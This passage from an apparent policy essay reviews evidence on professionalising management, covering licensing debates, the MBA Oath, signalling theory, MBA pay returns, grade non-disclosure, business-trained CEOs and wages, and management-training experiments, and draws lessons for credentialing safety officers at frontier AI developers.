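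### Could anyone have licensed managers?

In October 2008, Khurana and Nohria used a *Harvard Business Review* article to revive the ambition of making management a profession. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why MBA Oath* quotes their call for a code of conduct and for managers to see themselves as "institutional custodians" with duties beyond the shareholder. Their earlier paper with Penrice had argued for a required education, an examination and continuing training. Richard Barker of Cambridge replied in the same magazine in 2010 that management is not a profession and can never be one.

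Barker's first objection, quoted in CBS News' *Maybe Management isn't a Profession After All*, is that the discipline of management has no boundaries. A licensing law has to specify what unlicensed people may not do. It can bar them from surgery, but it can hardly bar them from coordinating other people's work, because shop supervisors, head teachers and parents all do that. Khurana and colleagues concede in a note that the title of manager reveals little about its holder. They define managers as salaried employees who coordinate other people's labour in jobs that require a college degree, but they also include investment bankers and consultants, many of whom do not coordinate anyone's work.

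That addition was hard to avoid if the licence was to cover the people whom business schools trained. According to Butler, the share of Harvard's MBA graduates who went into fields such as finance and consulting rose from 23% in 1965 to 52% in 1985. An alternative would be to license a position, such as chief executive of a listed company, instead of an activity. That boundary would be workable, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of managers and fall far short of establishing a profession.

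The two sides agree more about managerial knowledge than they admit. Barker says there is no consensus on what a manager must know, and Khurana and colleagues say the basic principles of management "remain by no means evident". They disagree about whether this can change. Barker thinks it can't, because a manager's skill is integration, which means combining finance, marketing, people and everything else into one decision. Specialists can be tested in their own subjects, but integration is hard to test separately. LeClair (2010), in *Can business schools be professional schools if management is not a profession*, summarises this part of the argument and notes that Barker makes an exception for technical subjects such as accounting and finance.

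LeClair, who worked for AACSB, disagrees with Barker and defends business schools' right to call themselves professional. He thinks Barker overlooked what makes a school professional, namely a close link between research and practice and a purpose beyond self-interest. But he concedes Barker's point about the licence, writing that business schools "will never regulate who can become a manager", since almost everyone manages something.

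Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, had made a different criticism in *Managers Not MBAs* (2004). Larson's *The Challenge of Management Professionalization* quotes his claim that nobody can teach management "in advance of practice, out of context", as schools do with medicine or engineering. Mintzberg points out that schools regularly bring in substitute teachers, while no business would bring in a substitute manager for a day. A teacher can work in an unfamiliar classroom, but a manager depends on knowing the people and the business.

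Khurana and colleagues had already answered the claim that learning on the job rules out a licence. Many doctors and lawyers also say that they really learned their work on the hospital ward or by negotiating settlements. Professional education has an explicit part, which a school can teach, and an implicit part, which comes only from experience, and a licence can require both. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address the case of the substitute manager. If managerial skill depends heavily on one company, a general licence would be a poor guide to how its holder would do at the next one, however much supervised experience it required.

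In the same reply, Khurana and colleagues write that medicine and law moved away from apprenticeship only once their teachers could argue successfully for abstract, theoretical knowledge. If so, both fields had that knowledge before they restricted entry. Management's reformers built the schools first and were still looking for the theory a century later. In 1964 the sociologist Harold Wilensky compared eighteen occupations and found a common sequence of five steps toward becoming a profession, of which legal protection was the fourth. Larson quotes his remark that management was among the occupations tempted to "try everything at once".

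Barker objects that Harvard or anyone else could write a code of ethics for managers but would have no means of enforcing it, according to a training firm's summary, *'No. management is not a profession'* (MTP, 2010). Khurana and colleagues would have a governing body enforce the code, with the power to revoke licences. Enforcement therefore requires a licence, and a licence requires a definition of management and something to examine candidates on. American legislatures could have required a licence by law, but they had no strong reason to. The schools had asked for academic standing, managers had not organised to demand a licence, and shareholders could already dismiss a bad chief executive.

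A licence would also have had drawbacks. Khurana and colleagues admit that it would close managerial jobs to some people who now hope for them. They deny that it would stifle innovation, arguing that medicine advanced faster after it became a profession and that there would always be room for "rogue" entrepreneurs. But laboratory science was advancing at the same time as the medical profession and may explain most of that progress. And exempting people who found their own companies would leave some of the most powerful managers in the economy unlicensed.

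Barker has the stronger argument about a general licence for managers, mainly because management has no clear boundary. Heineman's account of the bar suggests that a profession can function with untidy knowledge and a mediocre examination, but it is much harder to see how one could function without an act that only its members may perform. Only lawyers may represent clients in court, and only auditors may sign an audit opinion. Sign-off on a frontier model would be an act of this kind, so Barker's first objection, about the boundary, has little force against a licence for safety officers. His second objection, about what the examiners would ask, still needs an answer.

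Larson also discusses Christopher Grey's explanation of the MBA, which has nothing to do with expertise. Grey, a British scholar of organisations, asked in 1997 how management could keep extending its influence without the technical knowledge of a profession. He answered that management education gives people values close enough to their employers' to make them "trustworthy and predictable". A firm that hires an MBA may be hiring for a kind of reliability, which would make good sense for a manager who will control the firm's money. A safety officer's credential would instead need to show reliability to people outside the firm.

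### An oath without a referee

In 2009, after the financial crisis, Harvard MBA students tried to write the missing code themselves. Peter Escher, one of the leaders, recalled in Carnegie Council's *Just Business Peter Escher on the MBA Oath* (2011) that they took the idea to Khurana and Nohria, who were already thinking about an oath. Max Anderson and 32 other students drafted the text, borrowing from oaths at Columbia and at Thunderbird, a business school in Arizona.

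The Harvard Gazette's *Some HBS students adopt ethical code* (2009) prints the oath. Signers promised to act "with utmost integrity", to obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law, and to safeguard the interests of shareholders, co-workers, customers and society. They also promised to represent the risks of their enterprise "accurately and honestly" and not to advance their own narrow ambitions at its expense. Last, they promised to be accountable to their peers for living by the oath.

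The promise about risks is clear enough to check. But the promise to safeguard four groups at once is open to Jensen's objection, because it doesn't specify what to do when closing a factory would help shareholders and hurt workers. The preamble says only that the signer will face difficult choices.

About half of Harvard's 886 graduates signed the MBA Oath at the end of Class Day in 2009, and the total passed 750 within days as students elsewhere joined. Belfer Center's *Going Beyond MBA Oaths* also counted more than 400 signers at Harvard. *Why The MBA Oath Is Total Bunk* (Barry, 2012) reported that interest had waned within three years. ACC Docket's *An Assessment of the MBA Oath After 10 Years* found 9,290 signatures in all, but only 118 from the class of 2018, far fewer than Harvard alone had produced in 2009.

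The oath had no governing body, so nobody could investigate a complaint or remove a signer. One of the students who promoted it, a captain in the Marines, acknowledged that it wasn't legally binding but thought the symbolism mattered. She compared it to the oath that officers take at each promotion, in front of people who will help hold them to it. But Marine officers also answer to military law. The oath may have influenced some signers, but those who chose to sign were probably already more concerned about ethics than those who didn't.

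ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, suggests that business people want to keep as much "moral flexibility" as possible. That may be true of some. Another explanation is that signing the oath brought few practical benefits, since employers did not ask for it and graduates lost nothing by skipping it.

### The British title

British managers went further than an oath and created a title with entry requirements. The effort began with Edward Elbourne, a factory manager whose 1914 book on administration sold more than ten thousand copies during the First World War. He and a partner sent out 5,000 copies of a prospectus in 1919, and the Institute of Industrial Administration opened the following year. Unlike the American campaign, this one was led by a practising manager, but it still did not produce a profession between the wars.

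After the Second World War the Labour government set up the British Institute of Management to improve the country's industrial leadership. Larson writes that poorly chosen leaders and the stigma of being a Labour creation held it back for more than two decades. Its successor, the Chartered Management Institute, received a royal charter in 2002 and awards the title of Chartered Manager, which is a certification as defined in the earlier table. *Is Management A Profession*, from the Canadian management institute CIM, lists an academic qualification, professional experience, references and a code of conduct as what such titles involve in several English-speaking countries.

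Unlike the MBA, the title comes from a body other than the candidate's university, which considers experience as well as coursework and can hold members to a code. CIM nevertheless argues that management will become a true profession only if industry and society require a revocable licence or certification. A British company can appoint a chief executive who has no qualification from the Chartered Management Institute, and a manager who loses the title can keep the job.

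There is little evidence of the title's effects. Larson judges that the institute is still far from the goals set for its predecessor, but that judgment is about the institute's influence and doesn't measure its members' work.

The idea had also lost support among specialists by the time Khurana and Nohria took it up. In June 2005 Edward Brech, a management consultant in his nineties who had spent decades on the cause, told a workshop of historians in London that all British managers and directors should belong to a true profession. Larson, who chaired the session, remembers everyone in the room quickly raising a hand to disagree.

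## Did employers pay for what MBAs learned or for who they already were?

No law required employers to prefer managers with MBAs, but employers paid those managers well. Altonji and Zhu (2021), in *Returns to Specific Graduate Degrees*, cite American data from the early 1990s to 2015 in which people with MBAs earned an average of $115,161 a year and people with master's degrees in education earned $66,306. They warn against attributing this gap to the degrees, because people who choose business over teaching may well have earned more without any graduate degree.

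Some of the extra pay may therefore reward ability and experience that employers could see before the students enrolled. Some may reward ability that employers noticed only because of the degree, an effect called signalling. Only the rest would reward what the school taught.

### An education that teaches nothing

Spence's example shows how valuable education can look even when it is useless. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, and only the able ones, who are worth 2, find the schooling worth its cost. If the employer requires 1.2 units of schooling, an able worker spends 0.6 on it and keeps 1.4 of the wage of 2.

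Total output would stay the same if a government sent everyone through the course, even though an outsider would think the schooling doubles a worker's output.

The able workers may not gain from the arrangement either. If there were no credential, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 1.5 if the two groups are the same size. That is more than the 1.4 an able worker keeps after paying for school. If only a fifth of workers are able, the average is 1.2, and able workers do better with the credential. They therefore have most reason to want a credential when they are rare.

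Now suppose a new course costs everyone 0.3, whatever their ability. At a wage of 2, everybody enrols. The employer finds that graduates are worth only 1.5 on average, if the two groups are the same size, and cuts their pay to 1.5. Everybody still enrols, because the employer assumes that anyone without the credential is worth 1, and graduates keep 1.2 after the cost of the course. The employer never finds out that this assumption is wrong, since no one applies without the credential. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information and serves no function.

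A cheap examination can still sort people if weaker candidates find it much harder to pass, but an easy compulsory course for safety officers would not separate the strong from the weak. As MBA schools multiplied, the degree probably became a weaker signal, and employers relied more on the name of the school to tell candidates apart.

### The same person, before and after

In 2002 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Christina Fong reviewed the evidence on business schools and concluded that neither an MBA nor good grades in the program correlated with career success. They also found that the degree brought almost no economic gain unless it came from a top-ranked school. They cited consulting firms' own studies, which found that recruits without MBAs did at least as well as those with them.

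The consulting firms' experience suggests that an employer who is very good at choosing people can do without the MBA. It is weaker evidence about ordinary managers, because those firms chose from an unusually able group. The exception for top-ranked schools is also ambiguous, because they choose applicants with high test scores and good college grades, who would probably have done well anyway.

A better test compares each person's pay before and after the degree. Intelligence, upbringing and ambition don't change much in between, so they largely drop out of the comparison. *The economic returns to an MBA* (Arcidiacono, Cooley and Hussey, 2008) used this test on people who had registered for the GMAT admissions test. Some of them never earned an MBA, but they had at least considered it.

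This method lowered the estimated return to an MBA for most groups, especially graduates of the top programmes, who had much of their apparent advantage before they enrolled. But the estimate rose for full-time students at schools outside the top 25. Arcidiacono and colleagues found some evidence that people who took the GMAT but never got an MBA were stronger in workplace skills that are hard to measure. Perhaps people whose careers were going well saw less reason to leave for two years. Comparing MBA graduates with these people would then understate the degree's return.

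These results answer part of Pfeffer and Fong's case. The raw figures overstated the famous schools' effect on pay and understated that of many others. But the results don't show what the students were paid for, because a before-and-after comparison removes only the advantages that employers could already see. In Spence's example, schooling teaches an able worker nothing, yet he earns 1 without the credential and 2 with it. A researcher who followed him would correctly report that schooling doubled his pay.

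### What the Texas records add

Altonji, a Yale economist, and Zhu, of Vassar College, have much more data, drawn from Texas state records that follow people from high school through university and into work. Their 2026 report covers about 800,000 students at public universities over nearly three decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most popular graduate degrees don't pay off financially* (2026).

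Their simpler method compares people with and without a graduate degree, allowing for differences such as college grades and high school test scores. Their preferred method compares earnings before and after graduate school among people who studied the same subject at college and went on to the same graduate degree. The table gives the MBA estimates from their 2021 draft, converted from logarithms to percentages.

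| Group | Method | Gain in pay from an MBA |
|---|---|---|
| All MBA graduates | Compared with people without the degree | 26% |
| All MBA graduates | Before and after | 17% |
| Full-time students | Before and after | 20% |
| Part-time students | Before and after | 15% |
| Business majors | Before and after | 13% |
| Engineering majors | Before and after | 11% |
| Computer science majors | Before and after | 7% |
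| Majors in humanities, education, social science or fine arts | Before and after | More than 24% |

The gain in the second row is about a third smaller than in the first, even though the first already accounts for grades and test scores. Future MBA students therefore differed from others in ways that college records did not fully capture, perhaps including a preference for well-paid work.

The 17% has held up, as TaxProf Blog's *New Data on Whether Graduate Degrees Pay Off* (2026) quotes the later report's figures as 16% for an MBA, 59% for a law degree and 110% for a medical degree. Pfeffer and Fong were therefore too pessimistic about the average MBA, but closer to the truth about the weakest schools, since Altonji and Zhu found a negative average return for a group of unranked programmes. Among ranked schools, a rise of ten places added about two percentage points to the return.

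A rise of ten places in the school rankings was worth about 13% of the average return for an MBA and about 5% for a law degree. This may be because any law graduate who passes the bar may practise, whatever the school, while an MBA has no legal force and its value depends more on the school's reputation. Returns are much larger in law and medicine, but the law keeps people without the credential out of those jobs. That alone can raise pay, so the larger returns don't prove better teaching.

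The method works only if a person's earnings before the degree are a good guide to what they would have earned without it. Altonji and Zhu give the example of a teacher who decides she would rather work in business and goes straight to business school. Her teaching salary is too low a benchmark, since she could have moved into business without an MBA. The largest gains in the table are for people from lower-paying subjects, including education, where this problem is likely to be worst.

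The Texas data also omit anyone who took a job in another state. High earners are more likely to move, so Altonji and Zhu suspect they have understated the value of attending a better business school. A study of Texas provides little evidence about Harvard or Wharton, whose graduates work all over the world.

The average student also got a modest return. After tuition and lost earnings, the 2021 draft put the MBA's annual return at about 6%, compared with 17% for law and 20% for medicine. In Spence's model, too, the cost of education can use up most of the higher wage it brings an able worker.

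### Skill or signal?

Several of these estimates offer some evidence on whether the schools taught anything, but none is decisive. Business majors gained less from the MBA than humanities majors did, as one would expect if the degree teaches material that business majors already know. But the gap could also arise because humanities majors had more need to prove to employers that they could handle numbers.

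Many people work while they study for an MBA, and the Texas students earned an average of $49,492 a year during the course. An employer who has watched somebody work for several years should learn little about them from a new degree. Yet part-time students gained 15%, three-quarters of the full-time figure. That would favour skill over signalling if most of them stayed with the same employer, but not if most used the degree to move to a new one.

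*Human capital augmentation versus the signaling value of MBA education* (Hussey, 2012) tested the idea more directly. If the degree is mainly a signal, it should be worth less to people who had worked longer before enrolling, because they already had a track record. Hussey also checked whether the labour market rewarded the skills graduates said they had gained. He concluded that most of the return comes from signalling or screening, though training may contribute something.

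That is the best available answer for the MBA, though "most" may be too strong. People with ten years' experience may also gain less from a course because they have already learned its contents at work, which would be consistent with employers paying for skills. Graduates are also imperfect judges of what they learned, and errors in their reports would make the skills look less valuable than they are.

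A third explanation for the higher pay is the contacts students make. Khurana says that students largely see an elite MBA as a chance to build a social network. He quotes a colleague, Scott Snook, who had been following fifty Harvard MBA students and found that most of them saw it this way. A graduate who gets a better-paid job through a classmate earns more without having learned anything in class or used the degree to prove their ability to an employer. Researchers cannot use pay records to separate this explanation from the other two.

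Even when employers paid for skill, they may not have been paying for skill at managing. *Compensating Differentials, Tournaments, and the Market for MBAs* (Hussey, 2007) found that an MBA raised earnings but lowered the chance of holding a managerial job. Hussey called this especially puzzling because managers usually earn more than other staff, and he could not explain it by differences in productivity. The result is less surprising given how many graduates went into consulting and finance. The degree could therefore be an excellent investment for its holder while doing little to increase the supply of good managers.

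### Students who vote to hide their grades

Grades offer another test. If employers value what a business school teaches, they should want to know which graduates learned the most. At many of the best-known schools, employers cannot find out because students have agreed not to disclose their grades.

US federal law bars schools from giving a student's grades to employers without the student's permission. In 1994, Wharton's students adopted a norm of not disclosing their grades to employers either. *Grade Non-Disclosure* (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2011) reports that about 95% of them voted for the norm each year, while the faculty vocally opposed it. A majority of the 15 most selective MBA programmes had such a policy, but no school ranked between 20 and 50 did. Harvard once disciplined students who revealed their grades, but had dropped that rule by 2005. Cornell's students voted for grade non-disclosure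 in 2018, when most elite schools already had it, according to Poets&Quants' *Cornell Johnson Joins Grade Non-Disclosure Ranks* (2018).

Gottlieb and Smetters, both at Wharton, have a model that explains why students would pay a fortune for a signal and then vote to make it less informative. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the median student's ability is worth $100,000 a year to an employer. Studying hard would add $15,000 to her output, but she dislikes it as much as losing $10,000.

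If employers can see grades, she studies and earns $115,000, which is worth $105,000 to her after subtracting the effort. If they can't, no one has a financial reason to study, and employers offer every student the class average. A few exceptional classmates raise that average to $108,000, so she votes to hide grades. At a less selective school with fewer exceptional students, the average might be $103,000, and she would vote to show them.

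The students in this example vote to avoid studying even though it adds $15,000 at a cost of $10,000, so hidden grades don't prove that the courses are worthless. They do show that employers will pay high salaries to people from a selective school without knowing how well they did there, which is strong evidence that much of the degree's value comes from admission.

MBA students put less effort into their courses under grade non-disclosure. Poets&Quants' *Cornell Debates Grade Non-Disclosure Policy* (2012) cites surveys in which students spent 22% less time on academic work in the four years after a school approved the policy. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (2022) finds a drop of about 4.9% for a given course. The smaller figure is a more credible estimate of the policy's effect because it comes from a comparison with similar students who were not subject to it, whereas study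 time might have fallen over those four years for other reasons. Students at Wharton and elsewhere defend the policy by saying it lets them take harder courses without worrying about an embarrassing transcript, and that may be true of some.

The same research found that students with higher grades tended to get jobs with more desirable employers, and that non-disclosure weakened this link. So employers care about grades when they can see them. But a good grade reflects talent as well as study, and employers may be paying for the talent.

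### Why doctors and lawyers show theirs

Medical, law and accounting students rarely hide their grades. Gottlieb and Smetters attribute this to the exams they must pass before they can practise fully. The exams cover some of the same material as the classes, so studying for class adds less work for students who have to prepare for an exam anyway. In the invented example, the cost of studying might fall from $10,000 to $5,000. The median student would then be left with $110,000 if she studied and showed her grades, compared with $108,000 if she hid them, so she would no longer want to hide them.

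This is a point in favour of an outside examination for safety officers, because even an exam that adds nothing directly to their skill could make them take their courses more seriously. But the argument depends on the exam covering what the course teaches. If the exam tested memorised regulations while the course taught people to find flaws in an evaluation, preparing for the exam would take time from the course.

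In 1998 Wharton's faculty responded to hidden grades by deciding to dismiss students who finished in the bottom tenth in too many courses. Gottlieb and Smetters show that such a minimum standard makes weaker students work harder, but also strengthens support for keeping grades secret, because it raises the average pay employers will offer. Awards weaken that support because they let the best students stand out.

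A licence normally shows only that its holder met a minimum standard. If one safety officer barely passed and another found every error in the test material, a regulator would see only that both had passed. Publishing scores, or at least giving them to the regulator, would show the difference and give good candidates a reason to aim higher than the pass mark.

### When sorting is enough

Spence accepts that education may help put people in the right jobs even when it only signals ability and doesn't make anyone more productive. An employer who would otherwise choose at random saves the cost of bad appointments.

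The public can be satisfied with sorting too, as long as there are enough capable applicants. If 60 people applied for 20 posts as safety officers, and 30 of them could judge an evaluation competently, companies that chose at random would hire about ten incompetent officers. A signal that perfectly identified the competent applicants would let companies fill all 20 posts with them, without teaching anybody anything. But if there were 50 posts, 20 would still be empty after all the competent applicants were hired, and filling those safely would require training more people.

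Frontier AI has few developers and would need relatively few officers, which favours sorting. But the work is so new that competent applicants may also be scarce, and sorting applicants doesn't make any of them more competent.

Sorting also fails the public when employers reward a different quality from the one the public needs. A company that hires a poor manager because of an MBA bears much of the loss itself, so it has reason to trust the degree less next time. But if a safety officer approves a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Developers might even pay more for officers with a certain credential because those officers approve models quickly. Even a careful study of their salaries would then make the credential look successful.

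Examiners could test safety officers' judgement directly. They could give candidates old evaluations with known flaws, count how many flaws each person finds, and repeat the exercise with fresh cases after the course. If candidates then scored higher than similar people who had not yet taken the course, that would be evidence that the course had taught them something. If the scores did not improve but still predicted who went on to catch real mistakes, the test would be worth keeping but the course could be dropped.

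## Did trained managers run firms better?

A high salary shows what an employer expected from an MBA, not how well the firm did afterwards. Economists have studied firms' performance by comparing chief executives with and without business degrees, and by examining programmes that taught management methods to some firms but not others.

### Chief executives with an MBA

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested whether individual managers affect firms' decisions. Good managers may simply work for good firms, so they followed about 500 top executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. If a company starts buying other businesses when an executive arrives, and her next employer does the same after she joins, the habit is probably hers. They found such personal styles in acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting. On average, knowing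 who was in charge explained about four percentage points of the variation in firms' decisions beyond what the firms' own characteristics explained.

Bertrand and Schoar compared successive chief executives of the same firms. About 40% of the executives had an MBA. Return on assets, a firm's yearly earnings as a percentage of what it owns, was 1.2 percentage points higher under executives with an MBA. The average return on assets in the sample was about 19%.

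The MBAs also managed differently. They based investment more on whether the stock market valued the firm above the cost of its assets and less on how much cash it had that year, as finance textbooks recommend. They paid lower dividends and bought more companies in other industries.

Bertrand and Schoar say their method can't prove that the managers caused these differences. A board might choose a manager with an MBA because it already expects to expand. Return on assets is also an ambiguous measure of good management, because it goes up when a firm makes better products or when it makes the same products and pays its workers less.

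### Where the extra profit came from

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) uses data on wages as well as profits. It covers about 1,300 listed American companies and 2,366 Danish firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time, and compares them with similar firms that had no such executive during the period. The degree could be an MBA, a bachelor's degree or an executive course, so the results are not about the MBA alone.

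The table gives their estimates five years after the appointment. The labour share is the part of a firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) that goes to employees.

| Outcome, relative to similar firms | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per worker | 6.2% lower | 2.6% lower |
| Earnings of workers who stayed | 8.4% lower | 2.7% lower |
| Labour share | About 5 points lower | 3.4 points lower |
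| Return on assets | About 1.6 points higher | About 1.5 points higher |
| Sales, employment and investment | No clear change | No clear change |

The American wage data include sales but not value added, so the 5-point figure is converted from employees' share of sales. Employees received about $26 of every $100 in sales on average, and the appointment lowered that by about $1.70, or 7%. Taking 7% off a typical labour share of 65% of value added gives roughly 5 points. Workers' pay seldom fell in dollars, but it grew more slowly than at other firms.

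Shareholders in the United States gained, as dividends and share buybacks rose by 1.6% of the firm's assets and the share price went up. The rise in return on assets is about the same size as in Bertrand and Schoar's study, but Acemoglu and colleagues attribute it largely to lower labour costs, which casts doubt on the favourable reading of Bertrand and Schoar's result. A shareholder could reasonably say that these executives ran the firm better, but its employees could not, and the firm produced no more than before.

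The effect may have been large enough to matter nationally. Between 1989 and 2016, the proportion of employees at listed American companies who worked under a business-trained chief executive rose from 35% to 55%. Multiplying this 20-point rise by a 5-point fall in the labour share under such executives gives a national fall of 1 point, about a fifth of the American decline since the 1980s. But this calculation assumes that the same happened at private companies, and Acemoglu and colleagues had no data on the education of the people who ran them.

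### Was it the executive or the board?

Boards don't appoint chief executives at random. A company that already planned to hold down wages might look for a chief executive with a business degree to do it. In that case, it would be a mistake to blame the degree for the lower wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested this in several ways. Wages at the two groups of firms had followed similar paths before the appointment. The results were similar when the researchers counted only appointments that followed a retirement or, in Denmark, a death, because in those cases the board had not dismissed anyone to change course. Replacing one executive without a business degree with another had no similar effect, so a change of leadership alone could not explain the result.

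They then compared American companies by the make-up of their boards. When a chief executive without a business degree retired, a board with more outside directors who held such degrees was much more likely to choose a successor who had one. These boards had not held down wages before the retirement, but wages fell behind afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that the boards had wanted lower wages all along. Their argument is only half convincing, because a board doesn't run the company from day to day and might have needed a new chief executive to hold down wages.

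Acemoglu and colleagues' most informative test uses changes in export demand that executives don't control. If German demand for a product rises, for example, Danish firms that already sell it in Germany benefit, whoever runs them. They found that when demand rose, firms with and without business-trained executives increased exports, employment and investment by similar amounts. But for every 10% increase in value added per worker, executives without a business degree raised hourly wages by about 1.7%, while those with one raised them by essentially nothing. When exports fell, neither group cut wages.

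A board's earlier plans can't easily explain that difference, because neither the board nor the executive controls German demand. The two groups of executives seem to have been about equally capable but to have had different ideas about who should benefit.

### School or selection?

Executives may have learned those ideas at business school, where shareholder primacy took hold around 1980. Five years after a Danish firm appointed an executive who had earned a business degree after 1980, earnings per worker were 3.6% lower, compared with 1.1% lower for executives with older business degrees. Danish executives with economics degrees had no such effect, so being good with numbers doesn't by itself explain the lower earnings.

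Another possibility is that business schools attracted people who already thought this way. An earlier draft, Acemoglu, He and le Maire's *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), claimed to rule this out. It used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree, because a student who follows a role model into business has not necessarily chosen it out of indifference to workers. The 2025 version calls the question important but leaves it to a separate paper, so it is safest to treat the question as open.

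If business schools changed what their students thought a company was for, a compulsory course could change what safety officers think their job is. That would give considerable power to whoever wrote the syllabus. A syllabus written by AI developers might teach officers to think mainly about the drawbacks of delaying a release.

### No sign of higher productivity

Business-trained executives may have brought improvements that the figures don't show. The American estimates for sales and investment are less precise than those for wages, so a small gain could have gone undetected. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that the executives' wage policies might have cancelled out any improvements they made. In the United States, the rate at which workers left rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the best paid were especially likely to leave.

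Five years should have been long enough for a large gain to appear, since *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, a study of how chief executives spend their time, found that a new one takes about three years to affect a firm's performance. The study divides chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings with people from several parts of the firm, and "managers", who deal with core departments one at a time. Firms that hired leaders performed better, but the study attributes this to some firms having the wrong type of executive, not to leaders being better everywhere. If so, a board can't tell from a general degree whether the holder suits its firm.

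Acemoglu and colleagues say that other research on MBA chief executives and company performance, including two papers by Miller and Xu, has had mixed results. They know of no earlier study of the question that tried to isolate appointments made for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects. Without that step, a positive result could mean that MBAs improve firms or that firms already improving are more likely to hire them, and a negative result is just as hard to interpret.

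### Thirty-eight practices near Mumbai

Teaching is easier to test than degrees, because researchers can choose by lottery who receives it. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues did this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) with 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, which ran 28 weaving plants. The firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees each, but J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes factories with dirty floors, disorganized storerooms, and so many faults in the cloth that 19% of the workforce was employed checking and mending it.

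Consultants from an international firm taught the managers. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) lists 38 practices they recommended, all standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices covered factory operations, quality, stock, staff and orders. Every plant in the experiment got a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The treatment plants then got four more months of help, in which a consultant worked with the managers until the new procedures ran smoothly.

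Many of the problems arose because the plants did not use information they already had. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% reviewed them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety officers filed worrying test results but no procedure required anyone to act on them.

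Productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, rose by 17% in the first year. The treatment plants wove more because their looms broke down less often and they scrapped less cloth. They also needed fewer people to mend defects and kept less yarn in stock. Bloom and colleagues estimate that annual profits per plant rose by about $325,000, roughly doubling.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information was the main reason the owners had not already adopted such profitable practices. Many directors doubted the advice at first, so the consultants often began with easy changes in one part of the factory and moved on to harder ones when those worked. Competition had not driven out badly managed firms, because well-managed ones could grow only as fast as their directors' time allowed.

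### Nine years later

The researchers stopped observing the plants in 2011 and returned in 2017 to see which practices had lasted. The table shows the average proportion of the 38 practices in use.

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with four extra months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with the diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their improvement, and the other plants, which had improved less, had lost about two-thirds of theirs. The consultants and researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand, and on average they had expected larger losses. Conventional wisdom at one leading consulting firm was that such changes lasted about three years.

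The plants mostly kept the practices whose benefits had been obvious. Once plants had begun to record defects systematically, clear out old stock or service their looms before they failed, none of them stopped. Managers were quicker to drop wall charts, displays of written procedures and some of the daily meetings. No plant kept improving on its own, though admirers of Toyota's factories might have hoped some would.

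Whether a plant kept up a practice also depended on who managed it. In the treatment plants, managers and directors attributed well over half of the practices dropped after 2011 to the arrival of a new plant manager. But several firms had by then copied the methods to their other plants, where the consultants had never worked. A certified safety officer could take the credential to a new employer and leave nobody at the old one to keep up the checks. A regulator that looked only at certificates would consider the old employer properly staffed as soon as it hired a certified replacement, even if nobody had resumed the checks.

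The evidence on productivity after 2011 is weaker. Bloom and colleagues could afford only two months of the consultants' time in 2017, so they counted looms and employees instead of measuring output. By then, the programme had raised looms per employee by about 51%. They estimate that it had raised output per worker by about 35%, based on the relationship between looms and output in a survey of 113 local firms.

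Seventeen firms is a very small sample, and one was closing because its owner had died. Bloom and colleagues used statistical tests designed for small samples and still found a significant lasting difference in practices. They warn that some finer patterns, such as the faster decline in plants that had received less help, may be noise. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a trial that assigned whole companies to different training would probably detect only a very large effect.

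### Italian firms and American war factories

Governments have run much larger programmes, though not as experiments. After the Second World War, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and learn their methods, and helped other Italian firms acquire advanced American machines. The effect of the trips is hard to measure because, as Giorcelli explains in an article for ProMarket, better management makes firms more productive, but more productive firms are also more likely to adopt better management.

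An unexpected budget cut excluded some firms that had applied and would otherwise have taken part, so they could serve as a comparison. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) found that firms whose managers went to America performed better for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Trips and machines worked better together than separately.

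Bloom and colleagues quote productivity gains of 15% after one year and 31% after ten from an earlier version of the Italian study. Their own figures for India are close, at 17% after one year and an estimated 35% in the long run. The similarity is encouraging but shouldn't be given too much weight, because the firms, the teaching and the productivity measures all differed.

In India, advice faded faster when firms got little help carrying it out. Bloom and colleagues mention two programmes that gave lighter advice to smaller firms, which gradually abandoned it over three years. The Italian trips offered much less hands-on help than four months with a consultant in the plant, but their effects lasted. Perhaps managers who had seen a better-run factory for themselves needed less persuading, or perhaps good methods brought larger gains in a fast-growing country.

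Between 1940 and 1945, the US government's Training Within Industry programme sent instructors to train managers at firms producing for the war. For *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (2019), Bianchi and Giorcelli collected records on all 11,575 firms that applied. They argue that instructors were allocated almost at random, so that the trained and untrained firms would otherwise have fared about the same. The programme taught the management of staff, among other things, and any of its training improved a firm's performance.

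This is the best of the three for comparison with the MBA, since it comes from the same country and covers many firms. But wartime was unusual because the government was buying almost anything a factory could make, so a firm that learned to produce more could be confident of selling it.

### A method and a degree

The evidence is consistent with the idea that teaching people specific methods makes firms more productive, while a business degree only teaches them to keep more of the proceeds for shareholders. But it can't establish this, because the two groups of studies differ in so many ways.

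The Indian and American studies make different comparisons. The Indian study compared plants that got help with plants that got little, whereas the American study compared chief executives who had business degrees with others who nearly all had some other degree and, presumably, a long career. Finding that the business-trained executives are no more productive doesn't show that they learned nothing useful, because they may have learned at school what the others learned at work.

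The plants near Mumbai also had more left to learn than listed American companies did. They began with about a quarter of the 38 practices, which were already standard in American industry. A new chief executive of a listed American company would seldom find that routine machine maintenance was missing.

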